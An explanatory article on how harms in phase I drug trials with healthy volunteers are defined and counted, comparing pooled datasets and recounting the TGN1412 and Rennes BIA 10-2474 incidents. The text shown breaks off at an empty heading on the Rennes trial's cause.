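# The safety record of phase I drug trials in healthy volunteers, and what it shows

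## Phase I trials in healthy people and how their harms are counted

A phase I trial is an early trial of a drug in people. Researchers use it to learn how well people tolerate the drug, at what doses side effects appear, and how the body absorbs and clears it. Outside cancer medicine, most participants are healthy volunteers, who do not have the disease the drug targets, have passed a health screen, and can expect no medical benefit. They are usually paid. More than 100,000 healthy people a year join such trials worldwide, excluding trials of cancer drugs, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service.

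The known harm from phase I trials in healthy people is small, even though many of the compounds have never been given to a human before and animal tests are an imperfect guide to how people will react. In *Improving safety of first-in-human clinical trials* (2016), the European Medicines Agency counted about 14,700 phase I trials in the European Union since 2005, with 305,000 participants. About 3,100 of these were first-in-human trials, which give a compound to people for the first time. The agency knew of two severe incidents in that period. In one of them, in Rennes in January 2016, one volunteer died and five others went to hospital.

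There are three possible explanations for why these trials report few serious harms. The first is dose escalation. Researchers start with a low dose, raise it in steps and study the results before each increase, so they detect harms while they are still mild. The second is selection. Most compounds that reach human testing are mild, and screening admits only volunteers fit enough to cope with the rest, so even a careless trial would usually have ended well. The third is that the record is incomplete, because staff fail to record some harms and sponsors never publish others. All three could be partly true, but if selection explains most of the record, dose escalation contributed less than people suppose.

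### Phase I trials and first-in-human trials

Researchers test a compound in cells and animals before starting human trials, which have four phases. The ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association, gives typical sizes in its *Guidelines for Phase I clinical trials* (2018). Phase I has 50 to 200 people, phase II has 100 to 400 patients, phase III has 1,000 to 5,000 patients, and phase IV, which takes place after regulators have licensed the drug, has thousands or millions. Phases II and III test whether the drug works in the people who need it. Phase I mainly tests the drug's safety and how it passes through the body. Healthy people are convenient for this because they have no illness and take no other medicines that might confuse the results. Cancer drugs are the main exception. Older ones damage DNA, so researchers have traditionally tested them only on patients. *Trends of Phase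 I Clinical Trials of New Drugs in Mainland China* reports that 58% of the phase I trials it covers, from 2011 to 2020, used healthy volunteers and 30% used cancer patients.

Only some phase I trials are first-in-human. The label also covers a range of studies that sponsors run later, sometimes when the drug is close to approval or already on sale:

- A food-effect study compares the same dose on an empty stomach and after a meal.
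- A drug-interaction study gives the compound alongside an established medicine.
- A bioequivalence study checks whether a generic copy reaches the bloodstream as the original brand does. In *Pharmacokinetics and bioequivalence of sunitinib and Sutent® in Chinese healthy subjects*, for example, 24 people completed a comparison of two versions of a known cancer drug.

ABPI says that calling all such work "Phase I" can cause confusion, which matters for the safety record. According to EMA, about 21% of phase I trials were first-in-human studies, so roughly four in five trials gave people a compound that other people had already taken.

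*A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials*, a 2024 analysis of 65 trials at a research unit in Leeds, found fewer adverse events in first-in-human trials than in the others, so the later studies do not necessarily make the record look milder than it should. A likely reason is that the first doses are often too small to have any effect. But nine in ten of the events in Leeds were mild, and catastrophic harms may not follow the same pattern. The Rennes trial was first-in-human, and so was the London trial of 2006, in which six volunteers became critically ill.

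### The course of a rising-dose trial

Doctors first screen each volunteer by taking a medical history, doing a physical examination, running blood tests and recording the heart's electrical activity. In Britain, the clinic also checks a central register to see whether the volunteer has recently been in another trial.

Volunteers then spend most of their time waiting. *Safety, pharmacokinetic, and pharmacodynamic characteristics of SK-08, a soluble guanylate cyclase activator* describes a trial in which volunteers entered the clinic two days before dosing. On day 1 they swallowed a single dose after fasting for at least ten hours, and they ate four hours after the dose. Those in two of the dose groups went home on day 5, after a safety check, and came back once, on day 12.

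Phase I trials usually divide volunteers into small groups, called cohorts, and give each cohort a higher dose than the last. *Safety, pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics of ICP-332, an oral TYK2 inhibitor*, a 2026 report on a drug that acts on immune signalling, describes the usual design. The researchers enrolled 48 people in six cohorts of eight. Two people in each cohort went first, one on the drug and one on placebo, and staff watched them for 48 hours. These two are called sentinels, and they go first so that a dangerous dose should injure one person rather than six. Of the remaining six, five then received the drug and one received placebo. The next cohort could start only after the previous one had returned for its day 8 visit and the dose had proved tolerable. The last safety check was on day 28.

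In each cohort, six people took the drug and two took a placebo, so 36 of the 48 volunteers took the drug. Only six people took each dose, including the highest.

Researchers use the placebo group to count the complaints caused by the clinic stay rather than the drug. Fasting, boredom and a needle in the arm can give people headaches and sore skin.

Between doses, a committee with members from both the sponsor and the clinic reviews unwanted events, examinations, heart traces, laboratory results and, normally, drug levels in the blood. The protocol, the trial's written plan, sets out how the team chose the starting dose and which findings must halt dosing.

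Phase I trials test single doses first, then repeated ones. In the repeated-dose stage, as EMA's *Proposals to revise guidance on first-in-human clinical trials* (2016) describes it, each volunteer takes the same dose many times, for instance daily for a week, and later groups take higher doses if earlier groups tolerated theirs. *An oral, liver-restricted LXR inverse agonist for dyslipidemia*, a 2026 report on a drug for abnormal blood fats, describes both stages. The single doses were 0.5, 2, 6, 12 and 20 mg, so the dose rose fourfold, then threefold, then twofold, then by two-thirds. Trials normally raise the dose in large steps at first and smaller ones near the expected working dose. In the repeated-dose stage, volunteers took 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 mg every day for 14 days, with eight people on the drug and two on placebo in each group. They stayed in the clinic until 72 hours after the last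 dose and returned for a check 14 days after it.

Repeated dosing carries a risk that single doses cannot reveal, because a drug can build up in the body. Jung, Braun and Wensing (2020) point out in *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* that the death in Rennes happened during repeated dosing. They reviewed 12 multiple-dose trials at the drug company Bayer. Most had three or four dose steps, treatment lasted between 5 and 21 days, and about three people took the drug for every one on placebo.

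Sponsors now often combine single doses, repeated doses and a test of food's effects in one protocol. The ICP-332 team, for example, brought back volunteers who had taken 80 mg while fasting and gave them the same dose after a high-fat meal.

### Adverse, serious, severe and drug-related

Four words carry most of the weight in reports on these trials, and in ordinary speech they run together.

An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence during a trial, whatever its cause. One volunteer in the Bayer trials had a swollen cheek from an inflamed tooth. This counted as an adverse event and he stopped treatment, though the investigators did not attribute it to the drug. An abnormal blood result may not count if it was just as abnormal before the first dose.

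An adverse event is legally classed as serious because of its outcome. *Clinical trials for medicines*, the British regulator's guidance for trials from April 2026, lists death, danger to life, admission to hospital or a longer stay there, lasting disability, and birth defects, as well as events that needed treatment to prevent one of these. An event can count as serious even if it has nothing to do with the drug. One of the Bayer volunteers, who had taken only placebo, went into hospital after his last visit for a minor operation he had already planned, and Bayer's staff recorded a serious adverse event. They would probably not have done so under the British guidance, which generally excludes planned treatment for a condition that has not got worse. This was one of three serious events that Bayer reported among 496 volunteers.

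Severe refers to intensity. A headache that stops someone from doing anything all day is severe, but it is not serious if the person recovers without needing hospital care. An event can also be serious without being severe. Another Bayer volunteer fainted, and the staff rated the faint as moderate in intensity but serious because of its medical importance. The only event they rated severe in those trials was the planned operation. A trial can therefore report "no severe events" even if it had several serious ones.

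An event is drug-related if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. One Bayer volunteer on active treatment developed a racing heartbeat eight days after his first dose, and the investigators attributed it to the drug. The man who fainted was also on active treatment. He turned out to have a history of fainting that he had not disclosed at screening, and the investigators decided that the drug was not responsible. His history makes another cause likely, but the drug could still have triggered a faint in a man prone to them.

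### Who judges the cause

The investigator, the clinician who runs the trial at the site, usually decides whether an adverse event is related to the drug. Under the British guidance, sponsors should not downgrade that verdict. A sponsor who disagrees must report both opinions, and if the investigator cannot reach a view on a serious event, the sponsor must treat it as related. No comparable rule requires a second look when the investigator judges an event unrelated, and an event rated "unlikely" to be related on a World Health Organization scale counts as unrelated.

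Investigators are not always independent of the sponsor, as some sponsors run trials in their own clinics. The Bayer trials were also single-blind, meaning that volunteers do not know who is on placebo but staff usually do. ABPI notes that regulators do not require stricter blinding in first-in-human trials, and warns that this can cause bias.

For common complaints, comparing the drug group with the placebo group can show whether the drug is the cause. If headaches are much more frequent on the drug, nobody has to decide what caused each one. The comparison is useless for rare events. When there is a single faint among 370 people on active drug, the investigator's opinion is nearly the only evidence of whether the drug caused it. Many bioequivalence studies have no placebo group to compare with.

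### Choosing a denominator

An event rate also depends on the denominator. *Pooled bioequivalence study database from Turkey* reports 1,642 events, which is 6.29 per study or 0.21 per volunteer. Neither figure is the share of volunteers who had an event, because one person can have several. In the Bayer trials, 293 people had 621 events.

EMA's figures show how much the choice can change the result. If the earlier incident in its count is the London one, the two incidents together put twelve people in hospital, or about one participant in 25,000. They also amount to one incident for every 7,350 phase I trials, or one for every 1,550 first-in-human trials. The per-participant figure is useful for judging the average risk of taking part, while the first-in-human figure is more relevant to a volunteer about to take a compound that nobody has taken before. The per-participant figure probably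 understates the risk to healthy people, since phase I trials also enrol patients and EMA did not separate the two groups.

Most pooled studies calculate harms per enrolment, where an enrolment is one person's participation in one trial. Enrolments are easy to add up, but they don't all involve the same exposure. ABPI describes two ways to test six doses. In one, 48 people each receive a single dose of drug or placebo. In the other, two groups of eight people return for several rising doses each. Both plans deliver 36 doses of the drug, but the first has three times as many enrolments, so the same number of injuries would produce a rate one third as high.

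One person can also account for several enrolments, because some volunteers join trials repeatedly. ABPI's general rule of a three-month gap between drugs still allows about four trials a year. If the chance of serious harm is 1 in 1,000 per enrolment and trials are independent of each other, someone who joins n trials has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of being harmed at least once, or about 2% for twenty trials. The real figure could be lower if people who react badly leave the pool of volunteers, or higher if the effects of repeated exposure accumulate. Records kept trial by trial cannot show which is the case. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework*, a 2019 article, complains that researchers know little about the cumulative risk of joining one trial after another.

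Dividing the number of adverse events by days of monitoring corrects for trial length, since volunteers report more headaches in longer trials whatever the drug does. Jung and colleagues found that 49% of volunteers on placebo reported an adverse event in their repeated-dose trials, against 34% in Bayer's earlier single-dose trials, and they attribute the difference to the longer duration. But a daily rate is a poor measure of a reaction that occurs within hours of the first dose, because each later day without a reaction lowers the rate.

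The remaining choice is to count compounds, from which a regulator or sponsor can learn how often a new molecule turns out to be dangerous. This can give a much higher rate of harm than the other counts, because a safe compound goes on to many more trials while a dangerous one is stopped. For example, nine of ten new compounds might be harmless and go through ten phase I trials each, while the tenth injures someone in its first trial and goes no further. An injury would then have occurred in one of 91 trials, but with one of ten compounds.

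## What the pooled studies found

Pfizer's records give the most detailed estimate of how often healthy volunteers suffer serious harm. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues published an analysis of them in *The BMJ* in 2015. It covered 394 trials of non-cancer drugs that Pfizer ran between September 2004 and March 2011 at its three phase I clinics in Belgium, Singapore and the United States. According to Penn Today, 4,620 people enrolled a total of 11,028 times and had 34 serious adverse events, about three per 1,000 enrolments. The researchers linked no death or lasting disability to an experimental drug.

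A company's own files have an advantage over journal articles because they include trials that nobody wrote up. But one company's drugs, clinics and record-keeping may not be typical. Pharmacy Times' *Early-Stage Drug Trials Deemed Safe for Healthy Patients* notes that the researchers acknowledged this limit.

### How often serious events occur

Of Pfizer's 34 serious events, 11 were drug-related, seven resulted from study procedures, and 16 were unrelated to either. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the procedures include spinal taps, in which a doctor uses a needle to draw fluid from around the spinal cord. The unrelated events included dengue fever, and four of the 16 occurred in volunteers on placebo. Penn Today's examples of serious events are chest pain, blurred vision, raised enzyme levels, abdominal pain and cramps, any of which counts as serious if it puts a volunteer in hospital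 overnight.

Counting injuries from both the drug and the needle, there were 18 events, or one for every 613 enrolments. Drugs alone accounted for about one per 1,000 enrolments. The combined count is more relevant to someone deciding whether to join a trial, who has little reason to care which of the two causes an injury.

These rates would be higher per person, since Pfizer's volunteers took part in an average of 2.4 trials each. Dividing the 34 serious events by 4,620 people instead of 11,028 enrolments raises the rate from 0.31% to 0.74%, and the rate for drug-related events rises from 0.10% to at most 0.24%. The share of people harmed could be lower than these figures, because anyone who had two serious events would be counted twice. The figures also cover only Pfizer's clinics over six and a half years, and some volunteers probably joined other companies' trials as well. On average,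 there was one serious event for every 12 trials and one drug-related serious event for every 36.

Two smaller datasets have somewhat higher rates of serious events per enrolment than Pfizer's, though the counts are so low that chance could account for the differences. Fortrea, a company that runs trials for drug makers, recorded 15 serious events among 3,194 participants (0.47%) at its Leeds unit between 2016 and 2021. About 99% of those participants were healthy. *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials*, the preprint that reports these figures, covers only trials that tested an active drug, had a finished study report and recorded adverse events in a standard way. Bayer's 12 repeated-dose trials had three serious events among 496 men (0.60%).

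*Analysis of adverse events in early phase trials*, by Nistor, Fernandes and colleagues, gives more recent figures from ICON, another company that runs trials under contract. There were two serious events among 648 participants in 16 European phase I studies in 2023, also a rate of 0.31%. Neither event was drug-related. Some of the participants may have been patients rather than healthy volunteers.

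The table compares the three datasets known to consist almost entirely of healthy people. Rates are per enrolment, and the severe-event figures for Pfizer and Leeds are approximate because the sources report rounded percentages.

| Dataset | Source | Trials | Enrolments | Share with any adverse event | Adverse events per enrolment | Severe events per 1,000 | Serious events per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
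| Pfizer, 2004–2011 | Penn Today | 394 | 11,028 | 63.7% | 2.2 | 22 | 3.1 |
| Leeds, 2016–2021 | *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* | 65 | 3,194 | over 55% | 1.6 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Bayer repeated-dose, 2006–2019 | Jung and colleagues | 12 | 496 | 59.1% | 1.3 | 2 | 6.0 |

The share of volunteers with at least one adverse event is similar everywhere, between 55% and 64%, including 57% at ICON. Severe events vary much more. Pfizer had about eleven times as many severe events per enrolment as Bayer, but about half as many serious ones. Bayer's rates are imprecise because they are based on one severe event and three serious ones, but Leeds also had fewer severe events than Pfizer and more serious ones.

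One reason for the mismatch is that whether an event counts as serious often depends on whether a doctor sends the volunteer to hospital, and cautious clinics do that more readily. A clinic with a higher rate of serious events is therefore not necessarily more dangerous.

### What journal articles report

For *Risks of phase I research with healthy participants* (2016), Rebecca Johnson and colleagues instead searched five databases for phase I trials in healthy people published between January 2008 and October 2012. They found 475 that met their criteria, with 27,185 participants. Emanuel was one of her co-authors, so the two best-known studies of the subject did not come from separate teams. The datasets may also overlap, since some of Pfizer's trials from those years were probably published.

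The team included only articles that gave the number of people enrolled and figures for adverse events. It left out trials that deliberately infected volunteers, articles whose adverse event data were not in English, and articles that gave no figures for serious events. The effect of that last exclusion is hard to predict. It makes the trials look more dangerous than they were if authors gave no figures because there were no serious events, but safer if authors chose not to report events that did occur.

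The median rates of serious and severe events in the review's trials were both zero per 1,000 treated participants per day of monitoring. The upper quartiles were also zero, so for each kind of event, at least three quarters of the trials had none. This is compatible with Pfizer's rate but only weakly confirms it, because at most 34 of Pfizer's 394 trials had a serious event, so their median would also be zero.

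Minor complaints are common enough for a median to be informative. The median published trial had 1,147 mild or moderate adverse events per 1,000 participants, and the middle half of trials had between 652 and 1,731. Pfizer's files record about 2,200 per 1,000 enrolments, a higher rate than in at least three quarters of the published trials. Pfizer's trials may have been longer, its drugs may have been harder to tolerate, or company files may list minor complaints that authors leave out of articles. Johnson and colleagues concluded that phase I trials cause mild and moderate harm but carry a low risk of severe harm. They added that only greater openness about unpublished trials could show whether the same is true of those trials.

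### How much of the recorded harm is background

Most adverse events in these trials would probably have happened without the drug. Bayer's 12 trials give the clearest evidence, because the same company ran them all and each had a placebo group. Of the 370 men on an active drug, 62.4% had at least one adverse event, compared with 49.2% of the 126 men on placebo. Men on a drug were therefore only about a quarter more likely to have an adverse event than men on placebo.

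The result is similar for the number of adverse events. Jung and colleagues recorded 499 among the men on active drug (1.35 per man) and 122 among those on placebo (0.97 per man). If the placebo rate reflects what the clinic stay and ordinary life cause by themselves, about 72% of the events in the treated men would have happened without the drug. The share of volunteers reporting a problem was about four fifths as high on placebo as on active drug. The ratio was about the same in Bayer's earlier single-dose trials, where 42.1% of those on active drug had an adverse event.

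Stomach and bowel problems affected 15.4% of the treated men and 7.9% of those on placebo, and were the only group of complaints with a statistically significant difference. Nervous system disorders affected 24.9% of the treated men and 21.4% of those on placebo. Headache, the most common complaint, made up 14.8% of all events.

Young, Srinivasan and colleagues pooled 25 rising-dose studies at another drug company, Bristol-Myers Squibb, to learn how much healthy people's readings vary when they take no drug. The studies had a median length of 28 days. Of the 355 volunteers on placebo, 28 (7.9%) had headaches.

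Abnormal blood tests, like symptoms such as headaches, also occur in volunteers on placebo. Bayer's volunteers had all passed a screen for abnormal results. During their stay in the clinic, 4.0% of those on placebo and 4.9% of those on active drug developed a raised level of ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, to at least one and a half times the upper limit of normal. Creatine kinase, which leaks from muscle, rose in 7.1% of the placebo group and 4.3% of the treated group. Two other readings, lipase and the liver enzyme GLDH, were high in 7.6% of treated men and 4.0% of those on placebo, but the difference could be due to chance. Jung and colleagues suggest that the clinic stay, along with individual predisposition, may explain many of the changes. In a trial without a placebo group, staff could easily mistake these changes for early signs of organ damage.

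Nearly a fifth of the adverse events in Pfizer's trials occurred on the first day. Penn Today reports one hypothesis, that volunteers were reacting to giving up cigarettes, alcohol and coffee, as the trial rules required. This is plausible, but many drug effects would also appear on the first day if dosing began then. Comparing first-day adverse events on drug and on placebo would help separate the two explanations.

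The Leeds preprint found a similar mix of mild, moderate and severe events on drug and placebo. A difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The comparison leaves out how many events each group had, so a drug that doubled the number of events at every severity would leave the mix unchanged. The test also treats events as independent, although one volunteer can have several.

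#### Serious events on placebo

Serious events also occur on placebo, as did two of Bayer's three. One was the planned operation, and the other was a rise in ALT that staff found 37 days after the man's last dose and attributed to alcohol. His results were improving when the clinic lost touch with him. The rate of serious events was 1.6% on placebo and 0.3% on active drug, but three events are too few for a firm comparison.

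Early withdrawals because of adverse events, however, were slightly more common on active drug (5 of 370 men) than on placebo (1 of 126). The investigators attributed two of the five to the drug, one for the racing heartbeat and one for a rash on the buttocks and limbs.

The larger Pfizer data set allows a rough comparison of serious event rates on drug and placebo. Only 143 of the 394 trials had a placebo group, and volunteers on placebo had 2,528 adverse events, 10.3% of the total. If those 143 trials were of average size and, like Bayer's, gave placebo to a quarter of their volunteers, about 1,000 of the 11,028 enrolments were on placebo. The four serious events on placebo would then be a rate of 0.4%, compared with 0.3% for the 30 events in roughly 10,000 enrolments on the drugs. The estimate could easily be wrong, because four events are very few and some trials give each volunteer both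 drug and placebo in turn. It gives no sign that serious events were more common on the drugs, but the numbers are too small to show a real excess of one per 1,000.

The count of 11 drug-related serious events therefore depends on the investigators' judgements. Investigators at Pfizer judged only 24.1% of all adverse events unrelated to the drug, so about three quarters were at least possibly related. Curiously, they attributed 23 of the 34 serious events (68%) to something other than the drug.

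If Bayer's placebo figures are typical, investigators attribute too many everyday complaints to the drug. They may judge serious events more accurately, because doctors study these closely and some have an obvious other cause, such as dengue. But they may also hesitate to attribute a serious event to the drug, since doing so can halt the trial. The totals fit either explanation, and only the individual case histories could show which is closer to the truth.

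### The British guideline's 0.02%

The British industry's guidelines, published by the ABPI, give a much lower figure of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000, for the incidence of serious adverse events related to the drug. Pharmaceutical Technology, a trade publication, cites this figure to support the view that these studies mostly have "an excellent safety record".

The 0.02% covers only drug-related events, so the comparable Pfizer figure is 0.10%, not 0.31%. The fivefold difference is still too large to be chance. If the true rate had been 0.02%, Pfizer's 11,028 enrolments should have produced about two drug-related serious events. The probability of 11 or more would have been about 1 in 50,000, assuming the events were independent.

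ABPI cites three publications for its figure, the newest of them nine years older than the Pfizer study:

- Orme and colleagues (1989) surveyed twelve months of healthy-volunteer studies in Great Britain.
- Sibille and colleagues (2006) published a two-page article asking whether phase I could still be considered safe after the London trial.
- Kumagai and colleagues (2006) presented a nationwide survey of serious adverse events in Japanese healthy-volunteer studies.

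Much the same Japanese group (Kikuchi, Fukazawa and colleagues, 2006) presented results from *Second survey on serious adverse events in clinical pharmacology studies* at a toxicology meeting in the same year. ABPI does not say which publication the 0.02% came from, or whether it is an average of all three. It also does not give the number of events, the number of volunteers or the definition of "serious" behind the figure.

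The most likely reason for the gap is that the older surveys defined harm more narrowly. The British survey appeared in 1989, five years before regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan agreed on a common definition of a serious adverse event. If the older surveys covered only life-threatening events or lasting injuries, they would have missed much of what Pfizer counted, such as abdominal cramps that led to a hospital stay. Pfizer's rate would fall to 0.02% if only two of its 11 drug-related events met that narrower definition.

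The way researchers collected the data may also have lowered the figure. Surveys depend on clinics to reply and to report fully, and a clinic that had injured someone might be less likely to do either. Emanuel's team had company records of each trial. A survey might also have counted only events that the drug definitely caused, whereas current rules require only a reasonable possibility that it did.

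Pfizer's drugs or doses may also have been riskier than those in the surveys. Bioequivalence studies of familiar medicines, for example, would probably produce few drug-related emergencies, so a national survey that included many of them would show a lower rate than a company developing new compounds.

Pfizer's 0.10% is the better figure to use because readers can see how many events and enrolments it is based on and what counted as serious. Anyone who used ABPI's figure instead would be telling volunteers that the risk is a fifth as large without being able to say which events it covers.

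### Which trials the datasets cover

The Pfizer, Leeds and Bayer datasets and the published trials add up to about 42,000 enrolments, or somewhat fewer if some trials appear twice. That is less than half of the 100,000 or more healthy people who join such trials in a single year. *Over-volunteering in Phase I clinical trials* (Fukase and Bompart, 2026) reports 225,071 enrolments between 2004 and 2023 at Japanese clinics that use a shared national register. That is about 11,250 a year, as many as in the whole Pfizer study. The register is meant to stop people from joining trials too close together, so it stores names, dates of birth and the dates of doses and visits, but not whether anyone came to harm.

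The datasets also differ in the kinds of trial they include. Fukase and Bompart put the share of healthy-volunteer trials that are not first-in-human at around 90%. This is higher than would be expected from EMA's phase I figures, partly because Fukase and Bompart include bioequivalence studies and other work on approved medicines. Pfizer's 394 trials almost certainly included both first-in-human and later trials, and the overall rate of 0.31% is not broken down between the two.

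Bayer's researchers have published only on the earliest trials of each compound: single-dose first-in-human trials from 2000 to 2005 and from 2006 to 2016, and the first repeated-dose trials from 2006 to 2019. Jung and colleagues describe the risk as low throughout. Ten of the 12 compounds in the repeated-dose series had also been in the 2006–2016 single-dose series, so the two series largely cover the same drugs.

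Those 12 drugs were all small molecules, and seven were for heart and circulatory disease. Most acted on blood vessels, and the most common side effects, such as flushing, headache and a blocked nose, were what doctors would expect from such drugs. Staff could anticipate these effects and monitor them easily. The volunteers were all white men, with an average age of 34. Jung and colleagues, who all worked for Bayer, acknowledge that the compounds were too similar for the results to apply generally and that there were too few volunteers to reveal rare side effects.

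Newer kinds of drug are a larger gap in the evidence. Fukase and Bompart note that healthy volunteers now also receive monoclonal antibodies, drugs made of nucleic acids, and some cancer drugs that act on the immune system. ABPI warns that there is little evidence on the overall safety of biological drugs compared with conventional chemicals. It treats them differently partly because even one dose of a protein designed to resemble a human one can provoke an immune response.

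In the researchers' statistical model of the Leeds trials, biological drugs did not cause significantly more adverse events than small molecules, and drugs given by injection or infusion did not cause significantly more than others. This offers some reassurance, but the model compared the number of events, and an antibody could cause no more headaches than a tablet and still be more likely to cause a rare, violent immune reaction.

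The London trial of 2006 was such a case, and none of these datasets includes it. Pfizer and Bayer were not involved, the Leeds records begin ten years later, and the doctors who treated the volunteers published their account in 2006, before the period that Johnson and colleagues searched. The Rennes trial of 2016 is missing for similar reasons. Including either trial would have raised the rate of drug-related harm substantially. Adding the six men injured in London to Pfizer's records, for example, would have raised the number of drug-related serious events from 11 to 17, and the rate from 0.10% to 0.15%.

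## Deaths and mass injuries in healthy volunteers

The disasters in London and Rennes are documented in detail. The London volunteers fell ill after the first dose of a new antibody, so researchers had no human data from lower doses. The Rennes trial had tested eight single-dose levels and four repeated-dose levels before the disaster, without a serious adverse event.

### London, 2006: TGN1412

TeGenero, a small German company, developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, as well as a cancer of the white blood cells. The antibody binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells, the white blood cells that coordinate much of the immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one through the receptor that recognises foreign material and one through CD28. TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 alone.

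TeGenero expected the drug to multiply mainly regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system. This expectation, based on experiments in rodents, was surprising because most T cells carry CD28. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) suggests that the failure to explore this puzzle may have been the root cause of the injuries that followed.

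#### The starting dose

TeGenero tested TGN1412 in cynomolgus and rhesus monkeys because the drug binds to their CD28 about as strongly as to human CD28. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the monkeys received up to 50 mg per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. Their T cells multiplied, as intended. Levels of some cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals, rose moderately, but no animal fell ill. TeGenero took 50 mg/kg as the NOAEL, the highest dose with no observed harm, and chose one five-hundredth of that, 0.1 mg/kg, as the first human dose.

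The dose looks far less cautious by other measures. In a talk after the trial, *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines* (2006), Alasdair Breckenridge of the British medicines regulator put the highest dose with no effect of any kind at 0.3 mg/kg, only three times what the volunteers received. He put the MABEL, the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people, at 0.005 mg/kg, which would make the starting dose 20 times too high.

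The regulator approved the trial in January 2006, about a month after TeGenero applied. The local ethics committee asked for an immunologist's view of the animal results and got three replies. Only one, on TeGenero's headed paper, dealt with the trial's design. Its writer considered a cytokine release syndrome, in which immune cells release large amounts of proteins called cytokines, unlikely but possible, and promised close monitoring. Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the plan to dose eight people within two hours.

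#### The first day

Parexel, a contract research company, ran the trial in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital. On 13 March 2006 its staff gave the first infusion at 8.00 and another every ten minutes. Six men received TGN1412, the last of them at 9.00, and two received saline.

Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, the hospital doctors who later treated the men, describe their symptoms in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006). Five of the six had severe headaches, starting 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. The first man's headache could therefore have started at 8.50 at the earliest. By then four men had received the drug and the fifth was due to. Attarwala writes that the first man was already ill when the sixth got his infusion. The doctors' figures are consistent with this but do not establish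 it, because they are ranges for the whole group. If staff had waited two hours between men, they would have seen the reaction after injuring only one person.

Within an hour of the infusion, the median blood level of one inflammatory cytokine, TNF-α, rose from about 3 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre. After four hours it was close to 4,700. By then the men's blood pressure was falling, and their temperatures soon reached 39.5 to 40°C. One man had signs of respiratory failure at five hours. After about five and a half hours, staff gave the first steroids to reduce inflammation, and the men improved for a while.

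Blood samples from the eighth hour showed that lymphocytes, the group of white cells that includes T cells, had fallen to about 3% of their earlier level. Under the protocol, those samples went to an outside laboratory, so the clinic did not have the results while the reaction was developing.

Twelve hours after his infusion, one man's blood pressure had dropped to 65/40 and he could not get enough oxygen. Doctors put him on a ventilator in intensive care. They feared that the other five would also deteriorate and moved them there about four hours later. All six had failing lungs and kidneys and abnormal blood clotting, and needed a form of dialysis. The two who became most ill had received their infusions at 8.30 and 8.40, before anyone had symptoms.

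All six men survived, after 4 to 21 days in intensive care. One had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and all his toes. During the first month, all six had peeling skin and weak muscles, and five had trouble concentrating and finding words.

#### What the animal tests had missed

Investigators first looked for a mistake, and the police were informed in case of sabotage. Tests on the same batch of the drug found no contamination. The regulator found no errors in how Boehringer Ingelheim had made the antibody, and found that Parexel had followed the approved protocol. According to Attarwala, the regulator did find other shortcomings, such as poor medical records, an inadequately qualified physician and gaps in medical cover. Better cover might have brought the men treatment sooner, but none of these faults explains why the drug made them ill.

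The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. The group found no evidence of any cause except the antibody's action on its intended target, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. It also described drugs that act on only one species as inherently hazardous, because they will have weaker effects in test animals. The Academy of Medical Sciences had warned of the same problem in November 2005, a month before TeGenero applied to run the trial. The group's final report made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*, *The BMJ*).

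The group could not yet say exactly why the monkeys had stayed well. One early suspicion was that the receptor differed between the species. TeGenero had described the part of CD28 outside the cell as identical in monkeys and humans, but critics later found differences of up to 4% in the region where TGN1412 binds. A difference between the cells turned out to be a better explanation, according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*. The cytokine storm came from effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to threats the body has met before. These cells carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys, which nobody knew in 2006. Because the monkeys' cells lacked the drug's target, even a much larger dose might have left the animals well, so the 500-fold margin offered almost no protection.

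### Rennes, 2016: BIA 10-2474

The Portuguese company Bial designed BIA 10-2474 to block FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Bial hoped that more anandamide would relieve pain and anxiety. Other companies had already given FAAH inhibitors to people.

#### The doses already passed

Biotrial, a French contract research company, ran the trial. The first two parts tested single doses from 0.25 mg to 100 mg, a 400-fold range, and the effect of food. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports no serious adverse events in these parts. Four groups then took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg every day for ten days, again without a serious event. Each group had six people on the drug and two on placebo.

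The fifth group started on 50 mg a day on 6 January 2016, half the largest single dose (100 mg) but two and a half times the largest repeated dose (20 mg a day). After five days, each man on the drug had taken 250 mg, compared with 200 mg over ten days in the previous group. If the harm built up over several days, the single 100 mg dose was a poor guide to the risk of repeated doses.

#### The first admission and the sixth dose

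On the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, one of the men fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five men on the drug their sixth dose. Biotrial stopped the dosing later that day, once it was clear how ill the first man was. The other five went to hospital over the following days. RAPS, the professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reports that they had neurological injuries, though one had no symptoms. The first man died on 17 January.

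The decision to continue dosing drew the harshest criticism. France's inspectorate for social affairs found that Biotrial should have asked about the man's condition before giving anyone another dose, and should have told the other volunteers about his illness so that they could decide whether to go on. It also found that the company was too slow to inform the regulator. The effect of the sixth dose is uncertain, because all five men had already taken 250 mg and some of the damage may have already begun.

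#### The cause

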